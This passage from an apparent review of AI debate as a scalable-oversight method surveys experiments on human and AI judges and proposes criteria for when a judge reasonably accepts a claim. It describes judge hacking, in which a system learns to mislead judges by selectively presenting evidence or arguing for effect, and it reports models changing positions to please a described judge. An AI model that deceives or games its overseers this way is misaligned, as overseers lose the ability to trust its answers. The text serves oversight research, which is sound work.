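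Another baseline is the judge's accuracy when answering alone, which tests whether the AI systems' help is worth having. If the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, the judge alone should do little better than chance. A second version of this baseline gives the judge the text, to show how useful the same information is when nobody filters it.

Comparing debate with consultancy tests what the opponent adds. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But if consultants often mislead judges, debate can beat consultancy without making judges any more accurate than they were before the debate.

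### When only the debaters know the text

The earliest experiments with human judges showed no gain in accuracy from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the answers. Parrish and colleagues found that reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate, but reading passages chosen by people did.

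*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, since debates normally include replies. Judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues got a better result the following year. Their 19 participants, mostly members of a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Nearly all judges began close to 50–50, so their prior beliefs cannot explain much of this accuracy.

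Unlike in the earlier experiments, judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they thought worthwhile, and they could not see the story, which the earlier judges could skim under a time limit. Comparing the results with those of the earlier experiments does not show which change mattered. The debate and consultancy conditions were also not perfectly matched, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed over that period.

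Judges made fewer mistakes in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, so access to quotations does not explain the advantage of debate. Judges saw 3.5% of the story in the average debate and 5.8% in the average consultancy, because consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters did together and their sessions lasted longer.

The researchers read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict to find out why. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant could quote accurately and at length from other parts of the story. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the missing passage, but the judge had to suspect it existed. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a reason to quote that passage.

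Judges chose the wrong answer for different reasons, sometimes more than one in the same debate. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked evidence or used it poorly. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues considered both problems fixable, since debaters can become more skilled and a rule can require a second round. But more skilled debaters would also defend wrong answers better, so greater skill might not make judges more accurate.

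Overall accuracy shows less than separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 as the consultant and 74% of the time with human consultants. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 was the more trustworthy adviser, since judges did better with it partly because it was bad at lying. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Judges also rejected GPT-4's correct answers 26% of the time. Debates between two copies of GPT-4 had an accuracy of 78%, no better than consultancy with GPT-4.

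All these protocols look less successful when the judges' confidence is considered. Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalised confident mistakes and extra rounds. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people, and both AI conditions also averaged below −1. Judges could therefore be right most of the time and still score worse than if they had given each answer 50% and stopped at once. Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

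### When the judge has the same information

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, was the debater and consultant. Four models of varying ability, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, were the judges.

Debate was better than consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. The comparison with the judge answering alone was much less clear. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did better still when they simply received the text. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, the result depended on the judge:

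| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle rows the most informative, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. They concluded that debate helped these judges only slightly or not at all. If they had reported only the comparison with consultancy, the same debates would have looked consistently successful.

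One possible explanation is that developers had trained these models to answer questions rather than judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggested training judges for the task and repeating the experiment with people. Their judges were far weaker than today's models, so the results may be out of date, but the reason for including a judge who answers alone still applies.

### When judges already have an opinion

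Judges in the reading experiments had no views about the invented stories, but people supervising an AI system may have strong views about the questions they judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with existing views, using factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with sceptical views. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

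| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were not much more accurate than sceptical ones at the start, because a sound general view does not tell a judge whether a specific claim is true, such as one about how well homemade masks block aerosols compared with surgical masks. Rahman and colleagues reported that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but its advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

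In consultancy, judges who started out right ended up wrong about half the time when the consultant argued for the other side. The figures Rahman and colleagues give for each case, when combined, show that judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. Judges could therefore tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted most false positions.

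Debate also led to better calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy. The scale may explain some of this, because judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and someone with no idea whether a claim is true might well choose a number far below 50.

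Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in October 2026, with 507 human judges across five conditions. Each person judged only one topic, so experience with one debate could not affect another. The debates were about little-known technologies, which, unlike COVID-19, people were unlikely to feel strongly about. Judges chose between two specific statements before the debate or consultancy and again afterward.

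Among the 92 judges who assessed the same statements before and after seeing a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

An accuracy of 57.6% is modest for a choice between two statements. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the final figure alone does not clearly differ from guessing. The evidence for debate is the rise in accuracy, but some of that rise could come from the low starting point. Half of these judges had a mistaken general belief that made the false statement more plausible, and if unsure judges had guessed again, accuracy would have risen towards 50%.

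The pattern of changes suggests that more than guessing was involved. Nineteen judges switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way, a ratio of nearly five to one. If a group that began 41.3% correct had guessed again at random, the ratio would have been about three to two. In consultancy, 16 judges switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy changed little overall even though 34 judges switched.

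Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group of judges about a different but related pair of statements after the debate. For instance, a debate about US policy on supersonic flight might precede a question about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges asked about the original statements. The result was not significantly above chance, though it could mean that people learned something general from the debate.

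### Do several judges do better than one?

Carro and colleagues obtained their highest accuracy by combining judges' votes. They formed 72 groups of three from existing participants who had read the same debate in different parts of the experiment, then counted each group's votes. In the weighted version, the votes of more confident judges counted for more.

| Decision | Before debate | After debate |
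|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Majority weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both voting results were significant improvements on the votes before the debate (*p* = 0.028). They are not independent confirmation of the result for single judges, however, because some of the same people contributed to both. Voting also exaggerates differences around 50%. If each of three judges is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

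*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

If three judges err independently and each is right 58% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time. If each is right 43% of the time, the majority is right only 40% of the time. A debate that raises individual accuracy from below 50% to above it will therefore appear to help a jury more than a single judge. The benefit is real if the judges' errors differ, but voting won't correct a bias that all three share. In groups where most members began with the mistaken general belief, weighted voting was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4% before it.

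In another condition, people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was more useful, because more confident verdicts were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate in the single-judge and discussion conditions, 74.0% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts, but about a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

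### AI judges may know more and gain less

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they gave the debates to AI judges. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the change was not significant, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models changed little. Juries of AI judges did not gain significantly from debate, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

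Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges after the debate, but it had also been more accurate before, probably because it knew many of the facts from its training. Someone choosing a judge for these particular questions would look at final accuracy and prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to a person, but someone asking whether debate helps would look at the gain in accuracy and learn more from the human judges.

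To imitate people with opinions, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false general belief. Accuracy rose slightly for judges given the true belief and fell for those given the false one, so Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%. The researchers told the model to reason from its assigned belief but to abandon it for good reasons, so the experiment may have measured how the model balanced those instructions more than how well it judged.

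### Which way do the errors lean?

A judge's overall accuracy is less informative when an AI system chooses which answer to defend, because the system will usually choose the right one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one of the two debaters argues for the answer it would have chosen. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, the chosen answer was correct 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been 88% accurate.

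Open consultancy led to higher accuracy than open debate on those tasks because the consultant was usually right. But the judge was about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepted somewhat fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Open consultancy thus resembled protocol A and open debate resembled protocol B, except that consultancy had the higher overall accuracy.

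Elasky and colleagues found a similar pattern in May 2026, when they tested debate as a way to label answers for training. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct after receiving arguments from either the proposer alone or both the proposer and a critic.

Hearing only the proposer made judges more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. Macro-F1 rose by 7 to 16 points. On one programming pair, the gain was 14.0 points with the original wording of the judge's instructions and 7.3 points with simpler wording.

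Most of the judges approved too many solutions, but Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones when it saw them without any argument. Its largest change with debate was that it accepted more correct solutions. The critics also erred toward approval. They approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to correct ones, so a judge who follows such a critic will still miss some errors.

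The other two pairs showed no gain. Their critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues recommended measuring both the critic's advantage over the judge and whether the judge checks the criticism before using debate to produce rewards. They could not say which matters more, because they had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. They also found that later rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts, so a single criticism was as useful as a full debate for judging solutions.

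### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's verdict can match the ground truth by luck or because of a clue unrelated to the claim. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the software withheld the speeches until both were ready. Otherwise, judges could have become more accurate by noticing which debater took longer.

GPT-4's poor performance as a dishonest consultant may have given judges another clue. Michael and colleagues suggested that judges caught it in clumsy lies, or got it to make a good case for the other side, and inferred that its assigned answer was wrong. This worked well at the time but would fail against a system that lied more skilfully. The judges' high accuracy may therefore reflect how badly that consultant lied as well as their own ability to assess the answers.

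Elasky and colleagues reviewed judges' written reasoning to see whether the judge had checked the solution. For one pair of models, macro-F1 was almost the same under consultancy and debate, but the judge had checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and only 31% after debate. Someone looking only at the scores would have missed that the judge largely stopped checking when the critic was added.

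### Averages can hide the cases a system would exploit

An average also combines questions on which the judge is reliable with others on which the judge is close to guessing. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge in their debates was right on 82.5% of the easier questions and 65.7% of the harder ones. Debate improved accuracy over ordinary consultancy by 9 points on both sets, so it helped with harder questions too. But a developer who applied the overall figure to the harder questions would trust the judge too much. Accuracy also varied among human judges. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged.

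Even a correct measurement of judge accuracy holds only for the mix of claims tested, and judge hacking changes that mix. A judge might be right about 95 questions in 100 but always accept one type of false claim, which accounts for the other five. If a system learns to produce that type of claim whenever it can, the judge will be wrong most of the time.

Carro and colleagues acknowledged that their results describe average performance, because their debaters defended statements the researchers had written in advance. The results don't show the worst that a system could do by searching for claims the judge would wrongly accept. Michael and colleagues similarly noted that dishonest debaters might have had winning strategies that no participant discovered.

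### Accuracy requires an answer key

The answer key used to calculate accuracy may contain mistakes, so a judge can be marked wrong for a correct verdict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 13% of the verdicts that counted as errors in debates involved a faulty question or a plainly wrong official answer. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements from sources they considered reliable but did not have experts check them. Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between the instructions and the automatic tests in a programming benchmark after reading debates about its problems.

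Outside experiments, researchers lack an answer key for checking judges' accuracy. They try to get around this with sandwiching, in which judges who cannot do a task themselves work with an AI system on questions that experts can answer. The researchers then compare the judges' answers with the experts'. If the judges do well, developers may hope that the protocol will also work on questions that experts cannot answer. That inference is weakest where the new questions are harder or the system has had more opportunity to learn the judge's mistakes.

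## When is it reasonable for a judge to accept or reject a claim?

Judge accuracy measures only whether a verdict is correct, regardless of whether the judge was lucky or careful. Under the third standard, a judge succeeds by having good reasons for a verdict and reaching it because of them. Philosophers have studied for decades when it is reasonable to accept a claim, but mostly in arguments between people, so their ideas need some adapting to fit a person judging AI systems.

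### Seeking an effect and seeking understanding

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished two ways of using language to influence what people do. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that in strategic action, a speaker appeals to the hearer's desires and fears to get the behaviour the speaker wants. The hearer cooperates to avoid a threat or gain a reward, and need not see any merit in the speaker's aim. In communicative action, speaker and hearer cooperate because both freely agree that the aim is reasonable.

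For example, a builder who wants a client to approve a design can offer a discount for signing today or explain why the design will bear the load. Either may get the client to sign, but only the explanation gives the client something about the design to question.

Habermas thought that anyone who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that they could give good reasons for it. The hearer can accept or reject the claim. If the hearer doubts it, the two can test it by argument, which Habermas called discourse. The hearer can question whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether it is right for the speaker to say it. For example, someone who warns that the ice is thin might be mistaken, or might be saying so only to keep others off the pond.

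A speaker can also act strategically while appearing to offer reasons. The newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes speakers who use language normally, so that hearers wrongly believe they are trying to reach an understanding. Training a model on a judge's approval can produce similar behavior, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Habermas also described what people must assume if they are to treat a discussion as a real test of a claim:

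- Everyone who could make a relevant contribution can take part.
- All participants have an equal voice.
- They can say what they honestly think, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nobody is under pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and no observer can prove that one has. Habermas therefore used them as a check. People may regard an outcome as reasonable if they have looked for exclusions, suppressed arguments and manipulation and found nothing obvious. Someone assessing an oversight protocol can look for the same things. Consultancy, for example, excludes the opposing debater, who would have had a reason to quote the passage that the consultant avoided.

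Critics have objected to much of this theory. Several point out that strategic action need not be selfish, though Habermas tended to assume it was. According to the newer encyclopedia entry, most commentators also think his argument that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones fails. The third standard needs only the distinction between strategic and communicative action, which some of these critics still find useful.

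Habermas's theory may not apply to AI systems at all. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they have no experience of the world to support their claims and cannot question the rules that developers impose on them. Monti thinks that better explanations, such as showing which training sources bear on a statement, would at least treat users as people who are owed reasons, though the exchange would still not be between equals.

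We don't have to assume that the AI systems in a debate want to reach an understanding, since developers train them to win. Courts don't assume this of opposing lawyers either. Habermas's distinction between seeking understanding and arguing for effect is more useful for describing the judge's position. We can use it to ask whether the protocol gives the judge reasons to examine and the freedom to reject a claim, even if every AI participant is arguing for effect.

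### Testing an argument

A judge who answers yes or no based on reasons needs a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. The philosopher Trudy Govier proposed three tests for this, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) adapts them for evaluating AI systems. Suppose an AI assistant claims that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a newspaper report of an opening ceremony that year as its reason.

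- **Acceptability:** is it reasonable to believe the premises? The judge would want to see the report and its date.
- **Relevance:** do the premises bear on the conclusion? The report might describe an earlier bridge on the same site.
- **Grounds:** do the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion? The ceremony might have opened only the footpath, with the road following a year later.

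An argument that fails the relevance test also fails the grounds test, because irrelevant premises cannot support a conclusion. Grounds is the hardest test to pass, because premises can be believable and relevant but still give the conclusion too little support. The judge can apply all three tests without knowing when the bridge opened.

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors catalogued common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. For an argument from expert opinion, the questions include whether the source is an expert in the right field, what exactly they said, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion rests on evidence. An argument that fits a scheme provisionally supports its conclusion, but a critical question without a good answer can remove that support.

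Critical questions could help a judge who lacks subject knowledge or who, like many judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, does not suspect that a decisive passage exists. The type of argument determines what to ask, so the judge doesn't have to think of every objection.

The judge must still recognise a poor answer, and one warning sign is how the speaker responds when challenged. Walton and Erik Krabbe argued that discussion becomes pointless if one side never concedes a point, however strong the objection, or keeps hedging and never commits to anything.

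### When the judge cannot follow the reasons

Govier's tests require the judge to understand the argument. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and does not understand everything they say. He distinguished two ways their arguments could justify the novice in believing one of the experts.

A novice has direct justification for accepting an expert's claim when they understand the expert's reasons and see that they support the conclusion. A novice who cannot assess the reasons can still have indirect justification, based on how the experts perform in argument. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, the novice has some evidence about which of them knows more.

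Suppose two engineers argue in front of a novice about whether a bridge is safe. If one shows a photograph of a broken support, the novice can assess it directly, but when they argue about equations for metal fatigue, the novice can only notice who seems to be winning. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect practice in debating more than knowledge of the subject. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people favoured the side that used a manipulative style, which lends some support to that warning.

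Debate should in principle lead to direct justification, because the debaters narrow a large question until they reach one that the judge can settle, but judges sometimes rely on indirect evidence instead. Michael and colleagues' judges had direct evidence when they read a verified quotation and saw that it contradicted an answer, but they relied on GPT-4's performance when they inferred from its clumsy arguments that it was defending the wrong answer. An AI judge that repeats a critic's opinion without checking the solution, as some did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, has indirect evidence at best.

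Indirect evidence can be good, but it is particularly open to judge hacking because a system can learn to appear confident, responsive and consistent whether or not its answer is right. The system can also learn to fake direct evidence, though this is harder if the judge can check a quotation or run a calculation.

### A working definition

Habermas's freedom to answer yes or no, Govier's tests, Walton's questions and Goldman's distinction can be combined into a working definition. A judge accepts a claim reasonably when:

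1. the judge can examine grounds that bear on the claim;
2. someone has raised the serious objections, and the judge has seen adequate answers to them;
3. the judge would have given a different verdict if the grounds had failed.

The same conditions apply to rejecting a claim. The judge's grounds must be reasons against the claim, such as a false premise or a document that contradicts it, and the side defending the claim must have had a chance to reply. A judge who rejects a claim because its defender writes awkwardly has not met these conditions, even if the claim is false.

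The first condition rules out verdicts that rest only on a label or a confidence score. The second leaves room for judgement, because nobody can answer every conceivable objection. An objection is serious when, if correct, it would leave the claim without enough support. A judge often cannot tell when a serious objection has gone unraised, so this condition depends heavily on whether the protocol includes an opponent with the ability and incentive to find it.

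The third condition covers cases where good reasons are available but don't influence the judge's verdict. A judge might read a sound argument and accept its conclusion because the argument is long, or because the conclusion matches an opinion the judge already holds. The argument and verdict look the same as they would if the judge had been careful.

This condition is hard to check because a judge gives only one verdict on each case. An experimenter can instead compare two similar groups of judges, showing one group a sound argument and the other a version with a decisive flaw but the same length and tone. Suppose 80% accept the sound version and 75% accept the flawed one. At most 25% of judges would accept the sound version but reject the flawed one, so at least 55% would accept either version. Therefore, at least 55 of every 80 acceptances of the sound argument, or 69%, did not depend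 on the part that changed. If only 20% had accepted the flawed version, that share could be no higher than 25%.

This test works only if the flaw is decisive. If a newspaper report and the engineer's diary both give 1932, a judge who can no longer rely on the diary may reasonably keep the same verdict.

A verdict can meet or fail all three conditions whether or not the claim is true. The bridge again provides an example of each combination:

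| | Accepted reasonably | Accepted unreasonably |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | The bridge opened in 1932. The judge reads a report of the opening, asks whether it could describe an earlier bridge, and accepts the date after seeing a photograph of the present one. | The bridge opened in 1932. The judge accepts the date because the assistant says it is 99% confident. |
| **False claim** | The bridge opened in 1933. A newspaper and an official programme both give 1932, and a critic's search finds nothing to contradict them. Both were printed before a late postponement that no available record mentions. | The bridge opened in 1933. The assistant gives 1932 and cites a report about a different bridge, which the judge does not open. |

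All four cases are successes if success means agreement. If it means accuracy, only the two with true claims are successes, and if it means reasonable acceptance, only the two with careful verdicts are. To learn which of these a protocol achieves, a researcher has to record both whether the claim was true and how the judge decided.

### Withholding judgement

A judge should neither accept nor reject a claim when the grounds are too weak, a serious objection has no answer, or the argument depends on a step that the judge cannot follow. Bowman proposed the same for debates in which neither side makes a complete case.

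Withholding judgement differs from rejection. A judge who rejects the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 concludes that it opened in some other year. A judge who has seen only one unreliable source has no reason to conclude that. If the form offers only "accept" and "reject", the experimenter cannot tell whether a judge who chose "reject" found a mistake or was just unconvinced. Similarly, if the judge has to choose between two answers, the experimenter cannot tell a guess from a considered judgement.

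Letting judges leave claims undecided makes their accuracy harder to interpret. A judge who gives verdicts on 40 of 100 claims and gets 36 right has an accuracy of 90% on those claims, but has left 60 undecided. Someone comparing two protocols needs both the accuracy of the verdicts and the share of claims that received one, because a judge could achieve high accuracy by deciding only the easiest claims.

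Leaving a claim undecided has different consequences in training than in a single decision. In training, the developer must assign some reward to an undecided case. If the system receives nothing, the effect is the same as if the judge had rejected the answer, which may teach the system to avoid true answers that are hard to explain. In a single decision, someone must still choose what to do in the meantime. For example, an engineer who cannot decide whether a warning about a bridge is correct must either close the bridge or leave it open.

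### Reasonable verdicts can still be false

The judge in the table who accepted 1932 on good evidence was wrong. Any standard that permits judges to rely on incomplete evidence will allow such mistakes. Requiring certainty would prevent them, but then judges could accept almost nothing.

A judge who accepts a false claim in a single decision may have judged well and been unlucky. But in training, the system can learn to repeat the kind of false claim that won, and then the mistake is no longer bad luck. A capable system might show the judge only evidence that is accurate, relevant and apparently sufficient, while leaving out the evidence that would change the verdict.

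A good opponent is the main protection against this, but opponents miss things, as they often did in the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong. Some of those judges may have behaved reasonably, so the third standard cannot replace accuracy. If experts later find that many reasonable verdicts were false, the problem is probably in what the protocol showed the judge, and the developer needs to fix that before relying on the protocol.

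### Is a reliable protocol enough?

Another objection is that reasons matter less than results. People trust thermometers without knowing how they work. Goldman himself defended reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If judges were right 99% of the time after a certain kind of debate, a reliabilist could say their verdicts were justified even if they didn't understand the arguments.

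Insisting on reasons can also make verdicts worse. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, use the example of AI systems that diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer. People who have good reason to think such a system is likely to be correct have good reason to accept its diagnosis over their own inexpert opinion. A patient who accepted only diagnoses whose reasoning they could follow would make more mistakes.

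This argument is strong when somebody has measured reliability and it is unlikely to change. Doctors can test a removed mole for melanoma, so they can compare the system's verdicts with the truth. In scalable oversight, developers want to use a protocol on questions that nobody can check in this way, so they have to assume that its accuracy on easier questions carries over to harder ones. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's mistakes, so its reliability may change in a way that a thermometer's does not.

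Examining reasons gives the judge some evidence about the particular case. A judge who finds that a quotation does not support an answer can reject it, no matter how good the system's record is. This is less useful for a judge who often mistakes good arguments for bad ones, who may do better to follow a reliable system, though a protocol can tolerate a judge's mistakes within limits. The disagreement is largely about whether, on a new and difficult question, it is easier to trust a success rate measured on other questions or the judge's ability to check the reasons given.

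### Relying on experts

People also rely on experts whose claims they cannot check, and Schuster and Kilov give airline pilots and surgeons as examples. Passengers do not ask a pilot to justify each decision, and it would be strange to call them unreasonable for this. If the first condition required the judge to examine the expert's own reasons, it would rule out much of what people sensibly believe.

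A judge can also reasonably accept or reject a claim because of evidence about the expert who makes it. Goldman listed the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, qualifications, signs of bias and past record as evidence that a novice can use. An airline passenger can know that pilots must pass tests, that regulators investigate crashes, and that pilots have an excellent reason to want a safe landing. A passenger who learned that the pilot had no licence would change their mind about flying. The passenger's verdict thus depends on grounds they can examine, though these concern the pilot's reliability and not the flight plan.

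Evidence that a source is trustworthy is often weaker for AI systems than for human experts. A system's record on ordinary questions may not show how it behaves when it could earn a reward by misleading the judge. Developers may also have trained it to be persuasive, which gives it something like a bias in its own favour. Goldman noted that agreement among experts adds little evidence if they would agree regardless of the truth, as when followers repeat what a leader says. Agreement between two copies of the same model may also add little, because they can share the same errors.

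A judge can therefore reasonably defer to an AI system, but should know that they are deferring. "The system is usually right about questions like this" and "I checked the calculation" are different reasons for accepting a claim, and different discoveries would undermine them. Experimenters can ask judges for their reasons and record which kind each judge gave. Since people may not know what influenced them, experimenters should also compare these answers with how the judges behave when the reasons change.

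### Claims with no agreed answer

Experimenters cannot score judges on accuracy for some claims because informed people disagree about the answer. Schuster and Kilov give the example of whether a self-driving car should protect younger people at the expense of older ones. Marking a judge's verdict on that question right or wrong would mean taking a side.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 such questions, most about moral dilemmas. Four language models argued, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model every question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that all four models answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' own positions.

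Each model then chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its earlier answer. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but rarely did so without the description. This looks like what Habermas calls strategic action, because the choice of position depended on the hearer. The real judge had instructions to be objective, so the description influenced only the debaters.

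Debaters were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answers. But when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments, it generally preferred those that contradicted the debater's earlier answer, and it rated them as clearer and more relevant for all four debater models. So the arguments that won debates were not always the ones that looked better on their own. Because different AI models judged the debates and the individual arguments, this difference may reflect the judges' preferences as much as the quality of the arguments.

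The judge also chose the same position on a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspected that its existing opinions had a large influence, but one position may also have had better reasons behind it. The third condition would separate these explanations, because a judge that was responding to reasons should change its verdict when those reasons fail.

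A judge who meets all three conditions still faces a problem with contested claims, because other people may have to live with the verdict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and that nobody needs to identify the true moral principles first. Two common aims for AI systems are to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that these aims are incomplete and that their supporters offer the wrong kind of justification for them. It proposes principles that come from fair processes and says these principles can meet a standard of public justification.

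Schuster and Kilov distinguish two kinds of reason to accept a contested decision. One is that the decision is likely to be morally correct. The other is political, as when people accept the result of a fair election even though they think the wrong candidate won. Either kind would be enough, in their view, but they argue that three current methods provide neither: collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, RLHF, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a system to follow written principles.

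Nobody can independently test whether a judgement is morally correct. Supporters of collecting many judgements appeal to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Researchers can check whether people are usually right when they label photographs, but not when they judge whose life a car should protect.

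When a judge reasonably accepts a contested claim, this shows that one person had good grounds for it. People who disagree need their own reason to go along with it, such as having had a fair part in choosing the rules. Widespread agreement would not automatically give them one, since a system could get people to agree by leaving out whatever they dispute.

### Scoring the defence instead of the answer

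Henselmans and colleagues looked for something that researchers can measure when there is no agreed answer. They tested whether AI models could defend their decisions under questioning, using Walton's schemes to choose the questions and Govier's tests to score the replies. Nine models each considered 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas in four stages:

1. The model decided what to do and gave its reasons.
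2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in those reasons and adapted Walton's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and grounds, both individually and as a whole.

A model could score well with an argument about consequences or duties, as long as the argument survived questioning. The researchers ran the process separately for the reasoning a model produced before its decision and for the justification it gave the user afterwards. After some exclusions, they had 6,778 scored defences, counting each judge's scores separately.

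The models generally defended themselves well, though about 18% of the scored defences failed at least one test. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of those failures. Most failures occurred because the answers gave too little support for the conclusion or because the defence as a whole did not adequately address the questions, and almost none were due to irrelevance.

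The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones, but used more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Far more often, a model kept its conclusion but made it more conditional. The scores cannot distinguish evasion from a sensible response to a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledged this as a serious limitation, because a person who improves a claim after criticism has usually done something right.

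The models' earlier reasoning scored slightly higher than the justifications they gave users. The average differences were at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and may have arisen partly because a model defending its reasoning could see both the reasoning and the justification. For at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning. Arguments about consequences, for example, were about twice as common in the justifications.

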